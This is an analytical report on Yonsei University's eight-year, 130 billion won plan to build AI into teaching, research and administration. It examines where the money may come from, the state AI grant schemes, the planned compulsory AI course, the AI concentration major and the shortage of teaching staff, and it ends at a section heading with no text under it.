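# Yonsei University's 130 billion won plan to bring AI into teaching, research and administration

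## What Yonsei University announced

Yonsei University is a private university in Seoul, South Korea. On 27 November 2026 its president, Yoon Dong-sup, presented a plan to spend more than 130 billion won (about $97 million) over eight years, from 2026 to 2033, on bringing artificial intelligence into the university's teaching, research and administration. Yonsei wants to become what it calls a "human-centred AI campus". Under the plan, every new student from 2028 will have to take a course on AI, whatever their subject.

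Yonsei traces its founding to 1885 and the missionaries Horace Allen and Horace Underwood. Its main campus, Sinchon, is in western Seoul, and it has two others, the International Campus in Incheon and the Mirae Campus in Gangwon Province, to the east. The novelist Han Kang, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, studied there. In Yonsei University's *2026 New Year's Address* (2026), Yoon said the university has about 10,000 international students a year and celebrated its 50th place in the QS World University Rankings, a first for a private Korean university. Yonsei's next target is the top 30.

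*연세대, ‘사람 중심 AI 캠퍼스’ 비전 선포…교육·연구·행정 AI 전환 추진* (김, 2026), in the business daily Herald Business, is the fullest Korean account of the November event. It describes a "vision proclamation ceremony" in the Grand Ballroom of Baekyangnuri, on the Sinchon campus. An international conference titled "The Future of Work in the AI Era" followed. The conference marked the first anniversary of the Institute for AI and Social Innovation, which Yonsei founded in 2025 for cross-disciplinary research and which Yoon also heads. 김 gives the conference one sentence and names no speakers.

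Korean officials and companies call this kind of plan AX, short for "AI transformation", which means that an organisation rebuilds its work around AI rather than just adding a tool or two. Kim applies the term to all three areas of the Yonsei plan. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text how to answer questions and write prose or code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Most AI models train and run on GPUs, processors that do many simple calculations at once. A university that wants to do serious AI research of its own has to buy GPUs or rent time on someone else's.

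### The slogan and the reasons

Yoon gave the plan a slogan, which The Korea Times' *Yonsei University unveils $97.4 mil. plan for human-centered AI campus* renders as "Truth that Frees, Intelligence that Serves". The first half adapts Yonsei's founding motto, "The truth will set you free", a saying of Jesus from the Gospel of John. The motto's religious source reflects the university's founding by missionaries. Yonsei University still connects its origins with "the Christian spirit" and names truth and freedom as its values.

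The second half translates less well. "Intelligence" here is 지성 (*jiseong*), which is closer to "intellect". Korean uses a different word, 지능 (*jineung*), for the intelligence people attribute to machines, as in 인공지능, the ordinary term for artificial intelligence. An English reader could therefore easily take the slogan as a promise that AI will serve people, whereas the Korean means that people will do the serving. 김 explains the idea in roughly those terms, saying that Yonsei wants graduates who ask their own questions, check AI's answers, and then give their knowledge and abilities back to society.

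*Yonsei to invest W130b in AI-driven university overhaul* (Lee, 2026) reports Yoon's case for why a university needs such a vision now. It begins with a challenge that Yoon attributes to the world at large: "If AI provides the answers, why do we need universities?" Yoon gave two replies at the ceremony.

Yoon's first reply was that people who accept AI's answers uncritically "cannot be free"; they become free when they can verify the answers, question the reasoning behind them and discover something new. This adds a condition to the old motto that truth sets people free, because they must be able to tell truth from a well-worded mistake. Yoon's other reply was that knowledge is available anywhere, but a campus is the only place where people meet face to face, exercise judgement together and take responsibility for the outcome.

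These replies support different conclusions. If the first is right, students should learn to check what AI produces, but a good online course might still be enough. The second is a defence of campuses, and it would be about as strong if language models didn't exist. Together they give Yonsei a reason to teach verification and to teach it in person, but much less guidance on data centres or administrative software, which are also in the plan.

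The contrast between passing on knowledge and checking answers is also problematic, because checking requires knowledge. A student who has never learned to read a balance sheet will have trouble noticing that a model has misread one, and general advice to be critical will not help much. Perhaps Yoon would agree. Lee reports the view that universities must move "beyond" delivering knowledge, which could mean delivering as much as before and doing more. But in a speech six months earlier, Yoon spoke of moving "away from" a university that transmits knowledge, which sounds more like teaching less of it. The difference matters a great deal because teaching hours are limited, and a new compulsory course would have to replace something else.

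### Earlier versions of the idea

Yoon gave the speech, Yonsei University's *141th Founding Anniversary Commemorative Address* (2026), on 9 May. It sets out three directions for the university: become financially self-reliant, have its three campuses work as one, and go beyond using AI well to build a "Human-Centered AI Campus" that puts people rather than technology at the centre. The name and most of the reasoning were therefore in place half a year before the ceremony.

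Yoon's reasoning in May was perhaps a little more probing. Yoon asked what universities should do when knowledge seems to be everywhere, whose knowledge people are drawing on, and whether having a lot of it is enough. In Yoon's view, technology is only a tool, and humans contribute the ability to come up with questions worth asking. Whose knowledge AI supplies is a serious concern for a Korean university whose students may rely on models from American companies, but it is missing from the remarks the press quoted in November.

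In a May address, Yoon also promised that Yonsei would make AI part of the core infrastructure of teaching and research, teach every student to use AI responsibly, expand AI-based data analysis and research support for faculty, and make leading AI tools available to "everyone in our community". The university would also break down boundaries between disciplines and give students more chances to do their own research. The address contains no budget or dates for these commitments.

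The November announcement provided both, at least in part. It also extended the plan to administration, which the AI passage of the May address had hardly mentioned. The plan for language models may have narrowed, since 김 and The Korea Times both describe the platform as being for all students and neither mentions staff. This could reflect a change in policy or only a difference in phrasing.

The idea goes back further, to the New Year's address of January 2026, in which Yoon promised to build "systematic capacity in AI understanding and application" across every programme, for staff as well as students. Yoon stated the goal of joining the world's top 30 universities in the same paragraph. Yoon did not include competition for rank among the reasons given in November, but it probably played some part.

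On 5 May, four days before the anniversary address, the Science Ministry chose Yonsei as one of the first seven members of its AI-centred university programme, a state grant scheme, according to *정부, 연세대·고려대 등 7개 ‘AI중심대학’ 선정···AI 전문·융합 인재 양성 가속* in the Seoul daily 경향신문. 박 (2026) reports in *AI중심대학·AX대학원, 문제해결 중심 '교육 혁신' 주도한다* that the ministry formally launched the programme at Yonsei's Baekyangnuri on 29 September, two months before Yoon presented the university's own vision there.

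Seoul National University, Korea's leading public university, announced a similar plan, called "AI Native Campus", on 2 April 2026. ZDNet Korea's *서울대 "인간 중심 세계 대전환 이끌 것"...‘샤人(SHINE AI)’ 비전 선포* lists "human-centred" first among the four values behind it. The plan contains 47 action plans and covers education, research and administration, as Yonsei's does, as well as governance. At the November ceremony, Yoon said that the human-centred path which Yonsei had been first to confirm would become an example to Korea and the world. Seoul National had announced its plan almost eight months earlier, but it is not yet known whether Yonsei will be first to show that such a path works.

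By the summer of 2026, surprisingly little of the AI plan had appeared in Yonsei's formal planning. In June, Yonsei's planning office published *VISION-YONSEI 150 중장기 발전계획 중간평가 보고서* (2026), a review of the university's long-term development plan, together with revised programmes and budgets for the 2026 and 2027 academic years. The revised development plan has 112 programmes. Some involve AI or data, including one for data-based management and one for AI-assisted teaching tools on LearnUs, the university's online learning site. The planners listed the introduction of those tools among the steps whose schedules had changed. But the main text of the review does not include a programme for a human-centred AI campus or mention 130 billion won.

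There are at least two possible explanations for this, and both may be true. The plan may have taken shape between June and November, or the 130 billion won may cover projects that Yonsei already had under other headings and gave a common name at the ceremony. Much of the November announcement describes things that Yonsei already has, which gives the second explanation some support.

### The parts of the plan

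The table below sorts the parts of the announcement, as 김 and The Korea Times report them, by how firm they are. "Existing" means Yonsei says the item is already in operation, "dated" means Yonsei has named a year for it, and "undated" means Yonsei has only stated an intention.

| Area | Part of the plan | Status | What Yonsei has stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | AI Convergence Concentration Major (DAICE), which adds AI courses to a student's original major | Existing | 60 majors take part; about 17,000 cumulative enrolments |
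| Education | General course, "AI and Modern Society" (tentative title) | Dated: 2027 and 2028 | Opens in the 2027 academic year; compulsory for new students from 2028 |
| Education | Shared research training for graduate students | Undated | To form part of one AI curriculum from undergraduate to graduate level |
| Education | Multi-LLM platform, a single website with several companies' models | Undated | For all students |
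| Research | Institute for AI and Social Innovation | Existing | Six centres, 87 selected projects, 23 partner institutions in Korea and abroad |
| Research | Courses that the Graduate School of AI shares with other programmes | Existing | 44.8% of the school's courses |
| Research | Joint research environment on six AI data centres at Sinchon | Undated | Sites include the medical centre and the engineering and science colleges |
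| Research | Hybrid quantum-AI infrastructure | Undated | To support the same research environment |
| Administration | In-house platforms for student support, research analysis, planning and other tasks | Existing | Yonsei has linked them to a common data pipeline and data portal |
| Administration | "Intelligent" institutional research, meaning the use of the university's own data to guide its management | Dated: 2029 | Forecasts and simulations to cut repetitive work and inform decisions |

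Only the course and the management system have dates in the table. Computing has none, although it may well be among the most expensive items. Some of the undated entries are also hard to classify as existing or planned. Yonsei names the locations of its six data centres, which suggests that at least some of them are already running, but it describes the research environment that will use them as still to come. The platform of language models is also ambiguous, because Yonsei says it will "link" the platform with its courses but does not say when students can log in.

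The 17,000 "cumulative enrolments" count course places over the years, so a student who takes five courses is counted five times, and the number of people could be far lower. The 87 research projects are those the institute has selected, so that figure measures activity rather than findings.

All of these numbers come from Yonsei. The two newspaper accounts behind the table were probably both based on material the university supplied, since they give the same figures in nearly the same order, quote Yoon on what only a campus can offer, and end with the anniversary conference. Neither quotes a student, a lecturer or anyone outside the university, and neither breaks the 130 billion won down by purpose. Lee's article in The Korea Herald adds more of Yoon's speech and some detail about the compulsory course, also from the university's side. This is normal for coverage of a university's announcement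 and no reason to think the figures false, but the label "existing" in the table is based on Yonsei's description of itself.

According to Daum's *Yoon Dong-sup appointed next Yonsei University president*, Yoon's four-year term ends on 31 January 2028, a month before the Korean academic year begins in March. The new course will open while Yoon is in office. Unless Yoon serves a second term, another president will be in office when the course becomes compulsory, when the management system is due in 2029, and for most of the years in which Yonsei is supposed to spend the money.

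## The 130 billion won: size and sources

130 billion won over eight years averages 16.25 billion won (about $12 million) a year. Yonsei said "more than" 130 billion, so this average is a minimum. Actual spending will probably vary from year to year, since a university pays for GPUs when it buys them but pays its lecturers every year.

Yonsei has tens of thousands of students on its three campuses. The plan is worth about 540,000 won ($400) per student a year if there are 30,000 of them, or about 400,000 won ($300) if there are 40,000. That isn't much, given that the money has to cover research computing and office software as well as teaching.

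The plan can also be compared with Yonsei University's research income. In the May anniversary address, Yoon credited the university with 630 billion won in "secured research funding" but did not say over what period. If Yonsei secured that much in one year, the AI plan would add about 2.6% to it annually. If it took three years, the figure would be 7.7%. The plan looks small either way, but outside funders usually give research money for particular projects, and a president can't move it elsewhere. Even a few billion won a year that the university's leaders can direct as they like may have more effect than its size suggests. Some money may also be counted twice, because a state grant for AI research could appear in both totals.

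Sogang University, Yonsei's neighbour in western Seoul, gives a better idea of what this kind of money buys. According to The Korea Times' *Sogang University selected for government-led AI training project* (2026), Sogang will receive 16.25 billion won from the state over five years and five months, the same amount as one average year of Yonsei's plan. It intends to train master's and doctoral students in AI for manufacturing, and also plans laboratories, classrooms and a data centre. Twenty-six professors from seven departments and graduate programmes will work with two companies on seven joint projects a year. Yonsei's total would pay for eight programmes of that size, which makes it a large sum for new programmes but a rather modest one for rebuilding the work of a whole university.

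### The AI-centred university programme

Neither 김 nor The Korea Times says where Yonsei's money will come from. The most likely source for part of it is the Science Ministry's AI-centred university programme, which Yonsei joined in May. The ministry pays each member 3 billion won a year for up to eight years. The maximum, 24 billion won, would be about 18% of Yonsei's 130 billion.

The dates suggest that Yonsei has counted this grant in its total, although no source states this. Two other universities that joined the programme in 2026, Dong-A and Suncheon, give its period as 2026 to 2033, and Yonsei's plan covers the same eight years. Yonsei's long-term development plan, named after the university's 150th anniversary in 2035, would have suggested a different end date. It is also odd to announce at the end of November 2026 that spending will start in 2026, unless some of it had already begun.

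Under the grant's terms, each university would need a dedicated body that answers directly to its president, ZDNet Korea (2026) reported when the ministry invited applications in January. That body would oversee combined bachelor's and master's tracks, departments that combine AI with other subjects, better facilities for practical work, and changes to how the university evaluates and rewards its teaching staff. Changing staff evaluation and rewards may be the most demanding requirement, because a university can add a course without changing its criteria for promoting professors.

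Members must teach all their students basic AI and its uses. They must also offer "bridge" courses, which prepare students in the humanities, social sciences and medicine to combine AI with their own subjects. At Suncheon National University, in the south-west, for example, every student will have to take at least five credits of general AI courses, according to *국립순천대, ‘AI중심대학’ 선정···8년간 275억원 투입* (최, 2026). Students from outside computing will take eight credits of bridge courses before entering a combined major.

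Other conditions go beyond classroom teaching. The Korea Herald lists joint projects with industry, creative projects led by students, support for student businesses and AI education for local communities. ZDNet Korea adds long internships, seminars for people already in work, and free online publication of the lectures that universities develop. These are hard to find in press accounts of Yonsei's November plan. The plan also includes things the ministry did not ask for, such as quantum computing and a system for forecasting the university's own performance. The grant therefore seems to fit the education part of the plan well and the rest much less well.

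*"대학 AI교육 혁신"...'AI중심대학·AX대학원' 공동 출범식* (방, 2026) lists compulsory basic AI education for all students among the member universities' tasks. Yonsei had thus committed to something very like its compulsory AI course months before Yoon presented it as part of a vision for the AI era, so the course would probably have come without the November plan. That commitment does not show that Yonsei is teaching AI only because the ministry pays for it. Yoon had already promised such training in January, so Yonsei had good reason to apply.

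The 24 billion won is also a maximum. In January the ministry budgeted 25.5 billion won for ten universities under the scheme. This must be the money for the first year, since ten full grants would cost 240 billion, and it averages 2.55 billion per university instead of 3 billion. Yonsei may therefore receive slightly less than the maximum. Some of the grant probably also replaces older funding, because the seven universities chosen in May were all converting from an earlier state scheme for "software-centred" universities.

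The programme grew quickly. The ministry originally planned ten members in 2026 and, as 경향신문 reported in May, 30 by 2030. By the launch ceremony in September it had 18, and 방 reports that the ministry will assess another 38 software-centred universities for conversion in 2027. ZDNet Korea had reported at the start of September that the government wanted 67 members. Membership was a distinction when Yonsei won it, but it may soon be normal for Korean universities. Eleven of the 18 members are outside the Seoul region, and the ministry wants the same to be true of at least 70% of new members from 2027.

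Membership makes a university ineligible for at least one other source of money. The Education Ministry gives its own grants for developing basic AI courses, and 80 universities applied in 2026. 교육부's *2026년 대학 인공지능(AI) 기본교육과정 개발 지원사업 20개교 신규 선정* (2026) reports that the ministry chose 20 and excluded the AI-centred universities, which the Science Ministry was going to support.

### The AX graduate school grant

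Yonsei also holds a grant under a related scheme for what the Science Ministry calls AX graduate schools, which train master's and doctoral students to apply AI in a particular industry. 방 names Yonsei among the 15 winners and lists its research partners as Samsung Electronics and Wonik IPS, which makes equipment for chip factories. These partners suggest a focus on semiconductors.

Each winner sets up a joint research centre with its companies. Students have one supervisor from the university and one from industry, and learn partly through projects they lead. Nine universities appear on 방's lists for both this scheme and the AI-centred programme, so Yonsei's combination is common among the stronger applicants.

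The ministry pays up to 3 billion won a year for at most six years. Reports of the award don't give Yonsei's exact amount, but the other grants allow an estimate because they pay the full annual rate, or 250 million won for each month they run. Sogang will receive 16.25 billion won over 65 months, and Suncheon 15.5 billion won over 62 months. Hanyang University in Seoul won two of these grants, one for each campus, and 서울신문's *한양대, AI중심대학·AX대학원 동시 선정… 최대 565억 지원* (2026) puts them at 32.5 billion won together, or 16.25 billion each. Unless Yonsei negotiated unusual terms, it should receive about 16 billion won by the end of 2031.

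The two grants together would bring Yonsei about 40 billion won, or 31% of its announced total. Hanyang can expect up to 56.5 billion won in state money from the same two schemes because it has a second graduate school. That maximum would equal more than two-fifths of Yonsei's entire announced total.

At least one more state grant might belong in the total. 박 (2026), in *연세대, 교육부 ‘HUSS 사업’ 선정… 융합인재 양성 속도*, reports that two Yonsei colleges won 8.7 billion won over three years from an Education Ministry programme that combines the humanities and social sciences with AI and digital skills. Yonsei leads a group of five universities and may have to share the money with the other four. If Yonsei kept all of it and counted it towards the plan, identifiable state grants would reach about 49 billion won, or 38% of the total.

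### What other universities have published

Some universities have disclosed how much of their AI budget comes from the state. Dong-A University, a private university in Busan, did so through the city government. The state will provide 21.2 billion of the 25.2 billion won for Dong-A's part in the AI-centred programme, according to 남's *부산시 "과기부 인공지능 중심대학 공모 동아대 최종 선정…인재 양성"*. Suncheon has also published the state's share of both its grants, the second of which will pay for a graduate school of smart farming, according to 서울신문's *농대생이 AI, 공대생이 농업… ‘인재 사다리’ 놓는 국립순천대* (2026).

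| University and project | Total (billion won) | State grant (billion won) | State share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong-A, AI-centred programme | 25.2 | 21.2 | 84% | 남 |
| Suncheon, AI-centred programme | 27.5 | 21.2 | 77% | 최 |
| Suncheon, AX graduate school | 20.4 | 15.5 | 76% | 서울신문 |
| Yonsei, November 2026 plan | More than 130 | Not stated | Not stated | 김 |

The state pays for about four-fifths of the work at Dong-A and Suncheon, and local governments help pay for the rest. Suncheon's two projects together cost 47.9 billion won, of which the state provides 36.7 billion. If Yonsei's two Science Ministry grants covered the same share of its budget, the total would be about 53 billion won, less than half of the 130 billion it announced.

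So the two grants and an ordinary contribution from the university cannot account for Yonsei's figure. At least 75 billion won must come from something else. Yonsei may be putting in far more of its own money than Suncheon is, as a richer university could. It may also have counted research grants that its professors have won or hope to win, or the cost of computers and software that it would have bought anyway. How ambitious the plan is depends heavily on which of these applies, and a short table of the funding sources would show that.

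### Where the rest could come from

Private universities in Korea depend heavily on tuition fees, and the law limits how fast they can raise them, so they have a strong reason to look for money elsewhere. Yoon has made financial self-reliance a main aim. In a speech in May, Yoon described record fundraising and income from patents and from companies that grew out of Yonsei's research. Yoon also described a "Gap Fund", which helps researchers turn inventions into businesses and puts the returns back into research and education.

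Yoon valued Yonsei's subsidiary companies at 640 billion won, nearly five times the cost of the AI plan. That value is an estimate, and Yonsei can spend it only if the companies pay dividends or the university sells shares in them. Yoon gave no figure for donations, which are easier to spend, although donors often choose what their gifts are for.

The state also gives universities general funding without a specialised competition. The National Research Foundation of Korea's *Program Information* lists a 2025 budget of 795.5 billion won for this block funding. There are 138 eligible universities, 135 of them private, so the average is about 5.8 billion won each. The funding is meant to strengthen education, research and institutional management, which are almost exactly the three areas of Yonsei's plan. If Yonsei receives a share, as most accredited private universities can, it could reasonably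 spend some of it on AI. That would support the plan with money the university already expected.

Other state money is harder for Yonsei to get or too small to matter much. UA.News' *South Korea to allocate 600 billion won to 33 private universities*, citing The Korea Herald, describes a five-year Education Ministry scheme for specialised fields such as semiconductors. The ministry chose 16 four-year universities, all outside the Seoul region, and participants must cut admissions by at least 3% by 2030. Yeni Şafak's *Güney Kore'den öğrencilere ücretsiz yapay zeka erişimi* reports that the ministry also plans to spend about 20 billion won nationwide on students' AI subscriptions from March 2027, with universities paying part of the cost. The ministry found 167 universities interested, so the average would be only about 120 million won each.

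Some of the 130 billion won is almost certainly not new money, because the ministry had awarded Yonsei its grants before November. Those grants still add to the university's income, even if Yonsei announced them a second time under another name. It is less clear whether the other 80 or 90 billion won, which the known grants do not explain, is new. If Yonsei has set that aside from its own funds for projects it would not otherwise have undertaken, the plan is a large commitment. If most of it is ordinary spending on computers, staff and software, the November announcement mostly relabelled the existing budget. The main text of June's planning review does not mention the 130 billion won, which makes the second explanation a little more likely, though Yonsei could have found the money afterwards.

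### After the current president

Yoon's current term covers only the first 25 months of the 96-month plan. If spending is even, about a quarter of the money would be spent under Yoon, and later presidents would be responsible for the remaining 96 billion won or so. If they also serve four years each, the next term will end in January 2032, and the president after that will oversee nearly all of the plan's last two years. Yoon could serve again, but a second full term would still end before 2033.

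The state grants give the plan some protection, because a new president who abolished compulsory AI teaching, or the office in charge of it, would put up to 3 billion won a year at risk. Yonsei's own contribution has no similar outside check. A new president could postpone a data centre or spread the spending over a longer period, and people outside the university might never notice, because Yonsei has not published yearly targets.

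The government could also change its plans. At 3 billion won each, 18 AI-centred universities cost 54 billion won a year, and 67 would cost about 200 billion. To limit that cost, the ministry might well pay each university less or end some grants before the eighth year, as the words "at most" allow.

Even if every grant runs its full course, Yonsei will have to find more money elsewhere towards the end of the plan. From 2027 to 2031 the two Science Ministry grants could bring in up to 6 billion won a year, and Yonsei would need about 10 billion a year from other sources to keep up its yearly average. The graduate school grant will probably end in December 2031, which will raise that amount to about 13 billion won a year, just as another president is due to take over.

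## The compulsory AI course and the AI concentration major

Yonsei's AI course opens in 2027, becomes compulsory in 2028, and will reach more students than any other part of the plan. The Korea Times translates its title as "Artificial Intelligence and Contemporary Society". Neither that report nor 김's gives a syllabus, the number of credits or the instructors' names. Yonsei also hasn't said how it will grade the course, whether it will offer classes in English, or whether computer science students can skip it.

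The course might fit within Yonsei's existing technology requirement. The university's course handbook for autumn 2026, *2026-2학부과정 수강편람*, divides most general education into ten areas. Students who entered between 2022 and 2026 must cover at least eight, including "Information and Technology".

The simplest arrangement would make the new course the only way to meet that requirement. Students would then need no extra time, but they would lose a choice. At the medical college, for example, rules from January 2024 let students meet the requirement with a course from the AI concentration major, such as Python programming. They might instead have to take a course on AI and society.

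The Education Ministry's scheme for basic AI courses is closed to AI-centred universities such as Yonsei, but it gives some idea of what officials expect such a course to cover. 교육부's *2026년 대학 AI 기본교육과정 개발 지원 사업 추진계획* (2026) calls for courses that students from any discipline can follow. They must cover AI ethics, critical thinking and practice with basic tools, and leave out specialist material. Each of the 20 universities in the scheme receives 300 million won in the first year. Over two years, each must run at least two such courses and make at least one compulsory for new students.

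Seoul National University of Science and Technology already has a compulsory course, "Computational Thinking and AI". It carries three credits and has three hours of theory a week, with no practical hours (서울과학기술대학교, *2026 교육과정*, 2026). If Yonsei's course also carries three credits, it will make up about 2.4% of a 126-credit degree. That's enough time to explain how a language model works and why it sometimes generates false information, and to have students check some of its answers, but not to teach much programming as well.

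### How the AI concentration major works

Yonsei University students can add the AI Convergence Concentration Major, or DAICE, to their original major. They must have completed at least two semesters, be enrolled in a participating major and meet their department's requirements. The university accepts applications through its online portal each semester. According to its *Guide to Applying for AI Concentration Major for the 2025 Spring Semester*, students had about two weeks to submit a statement of motives and a study plan, each 500 to 2,000 characters long. They could combine DAICE with a double major. Departments can set their own quotas.

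DAICE has five curriculum models, X1 to X5, where X stands for the student's own subject. All five include core AI courses and the ordinary courses of the original major. The table shows what each model adds, according to Yonsei University's *Convergence Program*.

| Model | Further courses from the AI college | AI courses specific to the student's department | Courses that the AI college and the department develop or teach together |
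|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | No | Yes | No |
| X2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| X3 | Yes | No | No |
| X4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X5 | No | No | Yes |

X4 is the fullest model and probably the hardest to run, because professors from two colleges must plan courses together. X3 is easier to organise, since students take courses that the AI college already offers to its own majors. But students then have to work out for themselves how those courses relate to their own field, such as nutrition or history.

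The core originally had five courses. One teaches Python programming to students with no technical background, and another covers the data structures and algorithms that AI programs use. The other three are a general introduction to AI with examples from different fields, an introduction to data science, and a course on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. By the winter of 2023–24, Yonsei University had added a sixth course, on natural language processing and ChatGPT. That course was later the subject of a cheating case.

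The sixth course filled a gap in the original core. The deep learning course description lists convolutional and recurrent networks, which were leading designs in the 2010s, but not the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Lecturers may well cover it anyway, since the description ends with "and more", but a student could probably complete the original core without learning much about the kind of AI that most people now use.

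The core takes up 9 to 18 credits of a total that is usually 60 to 69, including the original major. Yonsei's summary lists six credits for each core course, but this must be a mistake, because the departments' tables list three and six-credit courses could not add up to the minimum of nine. At three credits each, six courses add up to the maximum of 18.

Departments divide the credits very differently. The figures below are from tables Yonsei drew up in 2023, and some departments may have changed their requirements since.

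| Department | Core AI courses | Department's own AI courses | AI college courses | Ordinary major courses | Total credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean literature | 12 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 69 |
| French literature | 9 | 6 | 0 | 51 | 66 |
| Psychology | 12 | 3 | 0 | 48 | 63 |
| Sociology | 15 | 6 | 0 | 42 | 63 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 3 | 6 | 57 | 69 |

Mathematics requires only one core course, fewer than the official minimum, perhaps because its students can go straight to more advanced courses in the AI college. Korean literature doesn't fit any of the five models because it adds nothing to the core courses and the ordinary major.

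Graduates' diplomas name their major followed by "AI Convergence Concentration Major". An early version of the rules also required students to pass a graduation evaluation for DAICE. The later version lists only the credit requirement, so Yonsei may have dropped the evaluation.

### One student's route

If today's other rules still apply, a student who enters the Department of Korean Language and Literature in March 2028 would spend the first year living in a dormitory at the International Campus in Incheon and take the compulsory AI course there. In the winter after that year, the student could apply for DAICE, explaining in writing why a literature student wants to learn about AI.

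From their second year, students are at Sinchon, where they have to bid for places in popular courses. Each humanities student gets 76 points a semester and can put no more than 36 on one course. The highest bids win, and the department that offers a course can give its own majors priority in a tie. A literature student who wants to take a Python course may therefore have to bid almost half the semester's points.

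The student needs four core courses and might choose Python, the introduction to AI, data science and natural language processing. Taking one a semester, the student would finish them at the end of the third year. They would not replace any literature courses. According to Yonsei University's *Credits for the major*, an ordinary single major in Korean literature takes 57 credits, the same number that DAICE students must complete. The AI courses add another 12 credits, or two-thirds of a full semester's work.

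The AI concentration suits students quite well, since they need only 12 credits to have AI named on their diploma, compared with 21 for a minor in Korean literature. An employer who reads "AI Convergence Concentration Major" might well assume that the student took more than four introductory courses.

By the end, the student could probably write a program that counts how often certain words appear in a few hundred novels, and would have some idea of how a language model summarizes one. But the 2023 requirements include no course in which a Korean literature specialist shows students how to use these methods on Korean texts, or where the methods go wrong. French literature does require two courses of its own, on the meaning and structure of the French language.

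The Education Ministry's scheme requires more of its universities on this point. They must create short AI programmes for subjects outside engineering, each with at least four courses and 12 credits, and build them around the subject's own data, such as texts in the humanities. They must also prepare teaching materials that other universities can use. 아시아투데이's *대학 AI기본교육 20개교, 첫 출범…인문사회 60% 집중* reports that 24 of the 40 planned programmes are in the humanities and social sciences. If the programmes meet these requirements, a literature student at a university with a much smaller grant could learn to connect AI with literature better than one at Yonsei. However, the scheme launched only in July 2026, so it is too early to tell how well the programmes work.

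### What the 60 majors and 17,000 enrolments mean

Yonsei announced that DAICE has 60 majors, but its summary of the programme refers to more than 40 departments. The summary is probably out of date. Yonsei's list of participating departments, dated 1 June 2026, contains 60 majors and gives the semester in which the university approved each one. It had approved 43 by the end of 2023.

The list also counts some departments more than once. History, for example, appears three times, for Korean, East Asian and Western history, and pharmacy twice, for its old and new degree programmes. The 60 majors belong to 55 different departments or programmes. Four of the 60 are for students who already study computer science or AI, and who add management or water data instead of adding AI to another subject.

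The range of majors is still wide, and includes theology, nursing, piano and church music. Surprisingly, the engineering college contributes only one major, civil and environmental engineering. Engineering students may learn enough computing in their ordinary courses, but Yonsei can't assume that those courses cover much AI.

The figure of 17,000 enrolments is harder to interpret. If everyone had taken four courses, it would represent about 4,250 people. But students outside DAICE can take the core courses too, and the medical college lets them count three credits towards their degrees, so some people have probably taken only one course. Yonsei hasn't said how many students have graduated with DAICE on their diplomas, which would be a much better measure of the programme.

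The enrolments show that Yonsei can already teach AI on a fairly large scale. All but six of the majors joined in 2023 or later. If nearly all the enrolments also date from the eight semesters since then, they average about 2,100 a semester.

Little of this growth can be due to the November plan. Expanding DAICE was already an aim of Yonsei University's earlier software-centred programme. The plan adds a promise to connect DAICE with graduate training and a platform of language models.

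### Graduate students

Yonsei hasn't described the shared research training it plans for graduate students or said whether it will be compulsory. Pusan National University, which is further along, announced in January 2026 that everyone entering its general graduate school from March 2026 must take a course called "Understanding and Applying AI for Researchers" to graduate. The course is divided into sections by field, including one for the humanities, social sciences, arts and sports. This seems a sensible arrangement for Yonsei to copy, because a historian and a chemist need to check different things in an AI's output.

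Third- and fourth-year undergraduates can already take up to two graduate courses a semester and four in all, and can count the credits towards either their current degree or a later one at Yonsei's graduate school. A student who has finished DAICE could use this rule to take courses at the Graduate School of AI before applying to it, although its professors can turn undergraduates away.

Yonsei cross-lists 44.8% of its Graduate School of AI courses, meaning they appear in the catalogue of more than one department. This usually makes it easier for students from each department to enrol and count the credits. A biology student, for example, might take a machine learning course without special permission.

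But the percentage counts courses, and a course with 30 AI students and one biologist counts as much as one with 15 of each. It also doesn't show who contributed the courses. Yonsei University's undated description of the school mentions 30 joint professors from 14 other departments. If many of them also list their home department's courses under the AI school, a high percentage could mostly reflect AI students taking other departments' courses. That would be useful too, but it wouldn't bring many students from other departments into AI.

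### Who will teach the compulsory course

The number of classes Yonsei needs depends on its intake, which the reports of the plan don't give. If 4,000 students enter the Sinchon and International campuses each year, which is probably about right, the compulsory course would need 100 classes of 40 students a year. A lecturer teaching three classes a semester would cover six a year, so Yonsei would need about 17 lecturers teaching only this course. With 100 students in each class, it would need 40 classes and seven lecturers, and with 200 students, 20 classes and three or four lecturers.

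The course would take 4,000 students a year, which would add about 2,000 places a semester to the roughly 2,100 that DAICE already seems to provide. So Yonsei would have to double its AI teaching for non-specialists within about a year. It could do this easily enough with large lectures or videos, but those would fit badly with Yoon's defence of the campus.

Location makes the task a little harder. Most first-year students spend the year in Incheon and can't take classes at Sinchon then. The AI college has one of the plan's data centres at Sinchon, and presumably many of its teachers are there too. Some lecturers would have to travel or teach online, and Yonsei restricts how much video-only teaching international students can take.

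The estimate also leaves out the Mirae Campus, and "every new student" may or may not include students there. The Education Ministry lets Yonsei's main and branch campuses apply separately for its basic AI scheme, so a commitment by one doesn't necessarily bind the other.

AI professors are scarce throughout Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Education Ministry to roll out mandatory AI courses at universities* (2026) reports that only 249 full-time professors specialised in AI nationwide in 2025, up from 128 in 2023. A vice president at a private university in Seoul told the newspaper that major universities often fill AI posts by sharing professors from computer science or cybersecurity. Part-time teachers from industry are also hard to recruit because of pay and scheduling.

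Yonsei's 17 lecturers would equal about 7% of that national total. The Graduate School of AI says it has only nine full-time professors, and it wants to recruit 23 between 2025 and 2027. These recruits would presumably spend most of their time on research and graduate teaching.

Gachon University, south-east of Seoul, has announced a much larger expansion. 동아일보 reports that it will add 150 full-time professors in AI and AX in stages and build up a teaching and research staff of 300, including people in non-tenured posts. Those 150 would equal 60% of all the full-time AI professors in Korea in 2025, though Gachon is probably counting more broadly, since a professor of nursing who uses AI could fill an AX post. The plan will still make hiring harder for other universities, including Yonsei. Yonsei's announcement has no comparable staffing target. This is a more serious omission than the missing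 syllabus, because the compulsory course may need many teachers, while a small committee could write the syllabus in a few months.

But AI specialists may not be the best people to teach a course about AI and society. A sociologist could probably explain AI's effects on work better than most computer scientists, and a lawyer could do the same for copyright. They would need some training in how the models work. The Education Ministry's scheme pays for such training, including pairing engineering professors with colleagues from other fields. If Yonsei did the same, the national shortage would matter much less. It would still have to free those professors from some of their other teaching, and a planning director quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily says that professors from different majors need better support to work together.

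### One course or many

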